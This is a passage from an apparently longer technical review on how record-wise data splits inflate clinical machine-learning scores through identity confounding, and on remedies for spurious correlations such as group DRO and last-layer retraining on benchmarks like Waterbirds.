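Each person has ten recordings. Suppose a model diagnoses a recording by finding one with the same speed in its training data and copying that diagnosis, or by guessing at random if it finds none.

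A record-wise split assigns recordings to the training and test sets at random, whoever they come from. If four of the 40 recordings go into the test set, every person has at least six in the training set, so the model always finds a match and scores 100%. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings in the same set. The model never finds a match, and its guesses are right 50% of the time on average.

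A model can also do worse than guessing. If the researchers held out one person at a time and the model copied the diagnosis of the person with the closest speed, it would get all four people wrong. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) found accuracies near zero for some people when they classified diseases from EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. They similarly explain that the model gives a new person the diagnosis of the people in its training data whom that person resembles.

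### How much the split changes the measured error

Saeb and colleagues compared the two splits on data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while they walked, sat, climbed stairs or did one of three other activities. With a record-wise split, the model misclassified 2% of recordings, even with data from just two people. With a subject-wise split, the error was 27% with two people and 9% with 30. It levelled off at about 7% when they trained on a larger share of the 30 people.

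Everyone performed all six activities, so identifying the person carrying the phone did not reveal the activity, and this is not a pure case of identity confounding. The low record-wise error probably came from learning how each person moves, which would be an advantage in a phone with one owner.

The researchers' simulation is closer to diagnosis, because each simulated person was either ill or healthy throughout. Leaving out a small noise term, each measurement was

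measurement = a × disease + b × person + c × occasion

where the person term stays the same across someone's recordings and the occasion term changes. When there were few people, raising b greatly increased the subject-wise error but not the record-wise error, because the model had already seen nearly everyone in training. Saeb and colleagues then tested the trained models on ten newly simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, and the record-wise estimate was far too low.

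Researchers often used the record-wise split anyway. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on predicting clinical outcomes from phone or wearable sensor data and found that 28 used it. The median reported error was 5.6% in papers with record-wise splits and 13% in those with subject-wise splits. The papers covered different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

### A test for identity confounding

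Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a permutation test that measures how well a model could do by recognising people alone. It works as follows.

1. Split the recordings into training and test sets record-wise.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label.
3. Train the model on the training recordings with their shuffled labels.
4. Measure how well it predicts the shuffled labels of the test recordings.
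5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compare these scores with the model's score on the real diagnoses.

Shuffling breaks the link between the recordings and the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test sets. If the shuffled scores are typically above chance, the model can recognise people. The share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one gives a p-value for whether the model has also learned about the disease.

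In the walking example, there are six ways to give two of the four people a Parkinson's label. The lookup model scores 100% with all six, including the real diagnoses, so its p-value is 1. Its perfect score is no evidence that it has learned anything about Parkinson's.

The researchers applied the test to data from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen recording from a patient above one from a healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing. For voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled scores centred on 0.95 and the real score fell in the middle of them, so the model was mostly recognising individuals. When participants tapped on the screen instead, the real score was near the top of the shuffled scores, so the model had learned something about the disease as well.

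Identity confounding weakened in larger samples, which included up to 240 people for voice. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. But the largest samples required only ten recordings per person instead of 100, which would also make individuals harder to recognise.

The test does not apply directly when a person's label can change. Showing formally that a model is recognising people also takes an extra step. For this step, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, also shuffle the recordings between people, repeat the whole procedure, and check how often the new median score reaches the original median.

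Other researchers have found the same problem in movement data. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a model trained to identify which child made each movement was right every time. The permutation test confirmed that models trained on a record-wise split to recognise autism were using the children's identities.

### What recent models lose when people are held out

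Researchers have since measured the loss for several kinds of data. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied speech in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, as did *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026), which concerns flare-ups of two lung conditions. For medical images and records, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) report results in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, as do Li and Oluwadare (2026) in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*.

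| Task | People also in training | New people | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression from speech, Yeh and colleagues | 97.7% | 58.7% | Accuracy |
| Lung flare-ups from speech, *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection* | 0.90 | 0.60 | AUC |
| Parkinson's from EEG, Del Pup and colleagues | Almost 100% | 85.4% | Balanced accuracy |
| Alzheimer's from EEG (three classes), Del Pup and colleagues | Almost 100% | 58.1% | Balanced accuracy |
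| Eight diagnoses from patient records, Bui and colleagues | 0.930 | 0.322 | F2 |
| Brain tumour type from MRI (four models), Li and Oluwadare | 96.7–98.2% | 92.5–94.6% | Balanced accuracy |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. F2 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed cases more than false alarms.

Yeh and colleagues made an especially clean comparison. They trained on 5,117 speech segments and tested on 714 segments from 38 people. In one condition, all the training segments came from other people. In the other, they replaced 714 of the training segments with different segments from the 38 test speakers. This raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 versions they tried and left it unchanged in the twelfth. The best version reached only 70.3% on new speakers. About 70% of all participants were not depressed, so a model that always answered "not depressed" might have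 done about as well.

They also tried training the network to discard information about the speaker. In the version shown in the table, this reduced speaker-identification accuracy from 91% to 67%, still far above the 2.6% expected by chance. Accuracy in detecting depression in new speakers rose only from 58.7% to 62.4%.

The chest X-ray data contain a real equivalent of the walking example. All X-rays of the same patient came with the same medical measurements and diagnosis labels. Bui and colleagues built a lookup table that copied the labels from matching measurements, with no learning. It scored 0.717 on a record-wise split, while the best trained model scored 0.737. On new patients, models that used only the measurements did slightly worse than labelling every case positive, which scored 0.335.

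The loss was much smaller for brain tumours, even though each patient had only one type, so recognising the patient would have given the answer. Tumours are visible in the scans, so the networks probably had a good general pattern to learn. Li and Oluwadare could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from recognising patients and how much from similarities in anatomy or scanning conditions. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images from another public collection of tumour scans to their source and found that 192 had another image of the same patient in the training set. Such overlap makes a score an unreliable guide to performance on new patients, but it does not show how large the error is.

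Del Pup and colleagues also found a much smaller gap in a task where a participant's identity does not reveal the correct class. Participants moved their left or right fist, or imagined doing so, and each contributed examples of all four classes.

Other EEG results vary widely. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a published stress-detection score of 0.9047 was about 45 percentage points higher than the score with people held out. Simpler methods can fail too. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, models that used hand-designed features of the signal lost more than 24 points, while a compact neural network still classified 72.7% of new cases correctly. Del Pup and colleagues cite *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a review of 63 EEG studies by Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), which found that only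 27% had clearly avoided using the same people for training and testing.

### When the system will serve the same people again

A record-wise split can seem reasonable for a system that will be used on the same people again. A brain-computer interface, for example, can learn from its user's earlier signals, and Del Pup and colleagues accept testing within the same person for that purpose. Gaël Varoquaux likewise argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) that a model predicting the course of a patient's illness may adapt to that patient.

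This argument holds only if the system has labelled recordings of each user before it makes predictions about them, and if there is something new to predict. If a diagnosis never changes and the clinic already has it on file, a model that recognises the patient adds nothing. The argument is much stronger for states that vary within a person, such as movement, tiredness or a flare-up of a lung condition.

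Even then, the test recordings should come from later sessions than the training recordings. A random record-wise split lets the model learn from recordings made after the one it has to classify. Saeb and colleagues point out that this would be impossible in actual use. Recordings made close together also share temporary features, such as slow drifts in an EEG signal. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends splitting one person's data by session or block.

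High scores on familiar people may be poor evidence of how well a model would work for them when they return. Each participant in Yeh and colleagues' data gave only one interview, so the training and test segments came from the same conversation. The 97.7% therefore does not show whether the model could detect a change in depression a month later. In the chest X-ray data, only 36% of images were labelled with diagnoses from the patient's hospital stay at the time. The rest had labels copied from an earlier or later stay. New patients' previous diagnoses did improve predictions about them, because the model could learn what such a history usually means and apply that to anyone whose history was available.

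Max Little, writing in the same exchange as Varoquaux, objects to subject-wise splits on statistical grounds. If people differ greatly, holding out one person may remove an essential part of the pattern from the training data. The model then underfits, or fails to learn the full pattern, and its error looks too high. This is a problem in small studies, and the fall from 27% to 9% in the smartphone data shows how much adding people can help. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs of underfitting, but underfitting cannot explain why their voice model predicted shuffled diagnoses with an AUC of about 0.95. And if a system will be used on new people, the test should also reflect how they differ from the people in the training data.

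### Matching the split to the people the model will meet

The right level of learning depends on whom the model will meet in use, and the data split should reproduce that situation.

| Whom the model will meet | What it can use | Split that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Known individuals | Their own earlier records | By time: train on earlier sessions and test on later ones |
| New members of known groups | Patterns across people, including reliable group cues | By person (subject-wise) |
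| New groups, such as patients at another hospital | Patterns that hold across groups | By group: hold out whole hospitals or sites |

A system that will be used on both familiar and new people needs a separate test for each group. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) uses one test for drivers who contributed training data and another for drivers who did not.

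Average accuracy can hide large differences between people the model has not seen. In an artificial EEG-like example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), accuracy fell from 97% to 71% when the test held out one person at a time. It ranged from 50% to 95% across individuals.

A subject-wise split prevents a model from recognising the test patients, but the model can still use a misleading group cue. In Little's example, all the healthy participants in a study are younger than the patients, so a model could pass a subject-wise test by detecting age. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) addresses this by testing on groups chosen so that age does not predict the diagnosis. Holding out whole sites, which Varoquaux describes doing for brain scans, can expose cues that work only at particular hospitals. It will not expose the age cue if patients are older at every site.

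The memorised individual can be a stimulus rather than a person. In studies of emotion, the label often depends on the stimulus, such as a film clip that every participant watches. A model can then infer the emotion by recognising the brain's response to a particular clip, though not by recognising the participant. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) found information about the stimulus in all the published models it examined, even though they were designed to work across people. Its test therefore holds out both the people and the stimuli.

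## Whether individual information is missing from the model or present but unused

A trained network that relies on a group cue may never have learned individual-level information, or it may have learned that information but given it too little weight in its answers.

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) supports the view that the intended feature is missing from the model. It analyzes a small image network that learns the misleading feature quickly during training, while its representation of the intended one hardly changes from its random starting point. Gradient starvation would have a similar effect. By contrast, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks often learn the intended feature well even when their answers mostly follow the cue.

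The two possibilities call for different remedies. If the feature is missing, the whole network needs different training. This might mean adding a recurrent memory or using less biased training communities, which researchers tried in the boat race. It might also mean adding examples of some individuals, which helped with the fictional biographies. If the feature is present, retraining the output may be enough, and that takes only minutes.

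### Four subgroups of birds

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, the dataset described in earlier sections. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. The network has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird, and the background is the group cue. The 4,795 training images fall into four subgroups.

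| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The rule "water means waterbird" is right for 95% of these images and wrong for all 240 exceptions, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A network with 97% average accuracy is only two points better than this rule. Waterbirds on land, the smallest subgroup, make up just 1.2% of the images, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

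High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds does not show that a network can tell individual birds apart. Many waterbirds share the features that distinguish them from landbirds, so a network that scores well has replaced one shared cue with a better one. Similarly, if every stone seller carried a pickaxe, a learner could be right about all the minority traders by looking for pickaxes, without being able to tell one trader from another.

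### Training for the worst subgroup

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which depends mostly on the largest subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which tries to lower the loss of whichever subgroup currently has the highest loss.

1. Label every training example with its subgroup, and give each subgroup a weight so that the weights add up to 1.
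2. Draw an example from a randomly chosen subgroup and measure the network's loss on it.
3. Multiply that subgroup's weight by exp(step size × loss), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to lower its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the subgroup's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Training gives more weight to subgroups with high losses, so the network learns more from them. The network never receives the subgroup label as an input and doesn't need it after training.

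Group DRO was not reliable with standard settings. Large networks fitted nearly every training image, including the exceptions, which left almost no loss to reduce in any subgroup. When the task was to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. The method worked when early stopping or a much stronger penalty than usual on large weights prevented a perfect fit. With the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training.

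Small subgroups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. To account for this, the researchers added C/√n to each subgroup's loss, where n is the number of examples in the subgroup and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues changed only these final weights, a method they call deep feature reweighting.

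1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the others.
3. Choose held-out examples with equal numbers from each subgroup, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Pass these examples through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the resulting features. The researchers did this for ten random balanced samples and averaged the weights.

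The table compares ordinary training with each remedy. The sentence task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The misleading cue in this task is a word such as "never". In the comment task, the cue is a mention of a demographic group, which correlates with toxicity.

| Remedy and task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 97.0% → 93.5% | 63.7% → 91.4% |
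| Group DRO, blond hair | 94.9% → 92.9% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| Group DRO, sentence pairs | 82.8% → 81.4% | 66.4% → 77.7% |
| Last layer, Waterbirds | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
| Last layer, blond hair | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Last layer, sentence pairs | 82.8% → 82.1% | 65.9% → 74.7% |
| Last layer, toxic comments | 92.1% → 87.2% | 55.6% → 70.1% |

The starting points differ partly because the two teams trained their networks differently. Retraining the last layer worked about as well as group DRO, although it left the network's features unchanged and used subgroup labels only for the held-out examples.

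Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of networks that had been trained with group DRO. On Waterbirds, retraining changed these networks' worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 90.0%, while it raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO had therefore mostly changed how much weight each feature got and done little to improve the features themselves.

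### Evidence that the feature is already there

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images whose background matched the bird | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network that had seen no exceptions could recognise the birds once the background was removed. The researchers found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of separate scores for the bird and the background. Suppose a duck adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". If retraining halves the forest's influence, the total becomes +0.5 and the network answers correctly.

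These networks had already been trained on a large photo collection, which may have given them some useful features. The researchers therefore also tested networks without that earlier training. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half, such as a coat or a dress. Both halves predicted the label perfectly in training. The networks relied on the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0% when the halves conflicted.

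The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal features. The probe could still identify the clothing accurately. It was much less accurate when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, unless the training data included a few conflicting pictures. A finer feature can therefore be missing, or at least hard to read, when the cue predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler.

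Retraining the last layer can also fall short with ordinary photographs. When an object's shape and texture suggested different answers, a standard network chose the answer that matched the shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without useful texture raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. The standard network may still have contained more information about shape that a weighted sum of its features was too simple to extract.

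### A swap test on ten traders

A swap test changes the group cue while keeping everything about the individual the same. Suppose a trained model has to guess what ten traders sell, and all ten belong to a group known for wood. A researcher gives the model each trader's identity code twice, first with the trader's own group label and then with the label of a group known for stone.

| Traders | What they sell | Guess with own label | Guess with other label |
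|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Wood | Wood | Wood |
| C, D, E, F, G | Wood | Wood | Stone |
| H | Stone | Stone | Stone |
| I, J | Stone | Wood | Stone |

The model's guess changes for seven of the ten traders. It would change for all ten if the model used only the label, and for none if it used only the identity codes. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, but it is a less direct measure because the 50% includes traders I and J, whose guesses become right only because the new label happens to point to the correct answer.

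The swap shows that the label determines the model's guess for seven traders, but not whether the model also represents what those seven sell. A probe could help test this by distinguishing the wood sellers from the stone sellers using one of the model's internal layers.

Identity codes make this harder than it is with birds. The codes pass through the network whether or not it has learned anything about the traders they identify, so a probe could memorise the right answer for each of ten codes. Researchers should train the probe on some traders and test it on others, so they need many more than ten. If the network has a general internal signal for "sells stone", the probe should find it in the new traders. If the layer contains only codes and group labels, the probe should do no better than the group baseline.

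Retraining the output layer would then show whether the model can use this signal in its answers. The retrained model also needs testing on traders outside the retraining data, because a new output layer could memorise codes, as a probe could.

A swap can also produce combinations that were absent from the training data, such as a familiar trader with an unfamiliar label, and the model's predictions may then be erratic. Removing the cue has a similar problem. In the pictures with two halves, a network might classify an empty top half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

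### When memorising exceptions is easier

An overparameterised network, one with far more parameters than it needs, can fit the same data in several ways. When classifying birds, it can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions, or rely on the bird and memorise the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation, because memorising an example requires larger weights and training tends towards small ones.

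Following the background in Waterbirds leaves 240 exceptions to memorise. If the bird were misleading in 10% of images, following it would leave about 480, so the background would be the cheaper choice. If it were misleading in only 2%, following it would leave 96. This count assumes that every example is equally hard to memorise. The researchers prove a similar result for a linear model with a clean cue and a noisy intended feature:

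squared size of weights using the cue ≤ a + b × number of exceptions

squared size of weights using the intended feature ≥ c × number of examples

where a, b and c do not depend on the number of examples. If exceptions are rare enough, the solution that uses the cue has the smaller weights.

Added capacity hurts worst-group accuracy when exceptions are rare and the cue is less noisy than the intended feature. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair, giving the rare subgroups extra weight. The narrowest network could not fit all its training data, and its worst-group error was 25.6%. The widest networks fitted the data perfectly and had better average accuracy, but their worst-group error was above 60%. In artificial data, the harm disappeared when they replaced the cue with noise or made the exceptions as common as the other examples.

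The extra weight helped the narrow networks because they couldn't memorise the exceptions and had to find a rule that covered them. The wide networks had already fitted the exceptions, so more weight changed little. Removing examples from the larger subgroups until all four were the same size worked better, because relying on hair then left less to memorise. A large network trained this way on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

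Later studies found that larger networks often do better. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) report that increasing model size did not hurt worst-group results in any of their setups, and that larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and the sentence task. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they used ordinary training and the earlier result depended on giving rare subgroups extra weight. Without that weight, Sagawa and colleagues had found poor worst-group results at every size.

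LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only with suitable class balancing, which evens out the number of examples per label. Unsuitable balancing can make results worse. For example, discarding landbird images until there are as few as waterbird images leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water. Showing the smaller class more often avoids this loss, but in two tasks worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training, probably because the networks memorised the few exceptions they saw repeatedly.

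*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) adds that memorising exceptions can bring the training loss to zero before a network has learned the better pattern. This is harmful if new exceptions will appear, but much less so if the same individuals recur, as in the market.

### Results without subgroup labels

Subgroup labels are often expensive or unavailable, so much recent work tries to do without them. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer can help even without a carefully balanced held-out set. They found that the benefit depended on the balance of the held-out set. Retraining gave a large improvement over ordinary training if the subgroups were more balanced than in the training data, but none if they were as unequal. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the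 features of each class bunch together during training but not in held-out data.

Some methods create this balance indirectly. Apart from a correction for class size, automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the right answer, and γ is a constant. With γ at 4, an example with a p of 0.10 gets 30 times the weight of one with a p of 0.95. The network makes more errors on exceptions, so they gain weight without anyone having to label them.

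Group labels still help on some tasks. *SAGE* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.9% for deep feature reweighting and 88.7% for DISC, which uses no subgroup labels. Their average accuracies are 93.3% and 93.8%, respectively. On MetaShift, another image dataset, DISC has a slightly higher worst-group accuracy (73.5% compared with 72.8%), but the difference is within the variation between runs.

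Some methods that train without subgroup labels still use them on validation data to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts these methods in a separate category. Algorithms can also try to infer the subgroup labels. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), correction methods generally did worse with inferred labels than with true ones, and for some datasets the inferred labels were too poor to use.

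None of these scores guarantees success on a new problem. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the task. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so differences of a point or two on it may mean little.

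The evidence is less clear for large models that take both pictures and text. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 test, misleading elements still greatly reduced these models' accuracy. But the models may also have relied on the surroundings when they answered ordinary questions correctly, so the test doesn't show whether they lack the finer information.

Park and colleagues' digital twins are better evidence about individuals because each person's record was in the prompt. Training the model on other people's records and answers improved its predictions for new people, so before that training it had probably left some of the individual information unused.

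### What higher worst-group accuracy costs

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points in every row of the earlier table, because the cue is useful when new data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there can be a trade-off between relying less on such a cue and having a low test loss. The Waterbirds average also weights each subgroup by its share of the training data, so the exceptions have only 5% of the weight.

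Whether retraining the last layer is worthwhile depends on how common the exceptions will be in use. If waterbirds on land were the worst subgroup both before and after Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer, accuracy on them rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while accuracy on all other images fell from about 98.4% to 94.2%. Assuming the other subgroups keep their relative proportions, the retrained network is more accurate overall when waterbirds on land make up more than about 19% of images. They make up 1.2% of the training data, and at that share the retrained network is less accurate overall than the original.

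Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest average accuracy a model can have on any mixture of the same subgroups. A developer who doesn't know the future mixture may therefore prefer the retrained network, which is at least 92.9% accurate on every subgroup.

Retraining the last layer lowers average accuracy less when the network has better features. Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of ConvNeXt, a stronger pretrained network, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy must therefore be at least 97%, close to the 98.1% that the earlier network had before retraining. Strong pretraining does not solve every task, however, since the same approach reached only 50% on satellite images from different regions of the world.

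Average and worst-group accuracy can also rise together if the original model did very poorly on the exceptions. With the strong penalty on large weights, switching from ordinary training to group DRO raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 95.7% to 96.6% and worst-group accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6%.

The harm to individuals depends on how reliable their records are. A learner that switches from the group label to complete, reliable records improves on both measures, but if it has only a few noisy observations of each person, ignoring the label could make its average performance worse.
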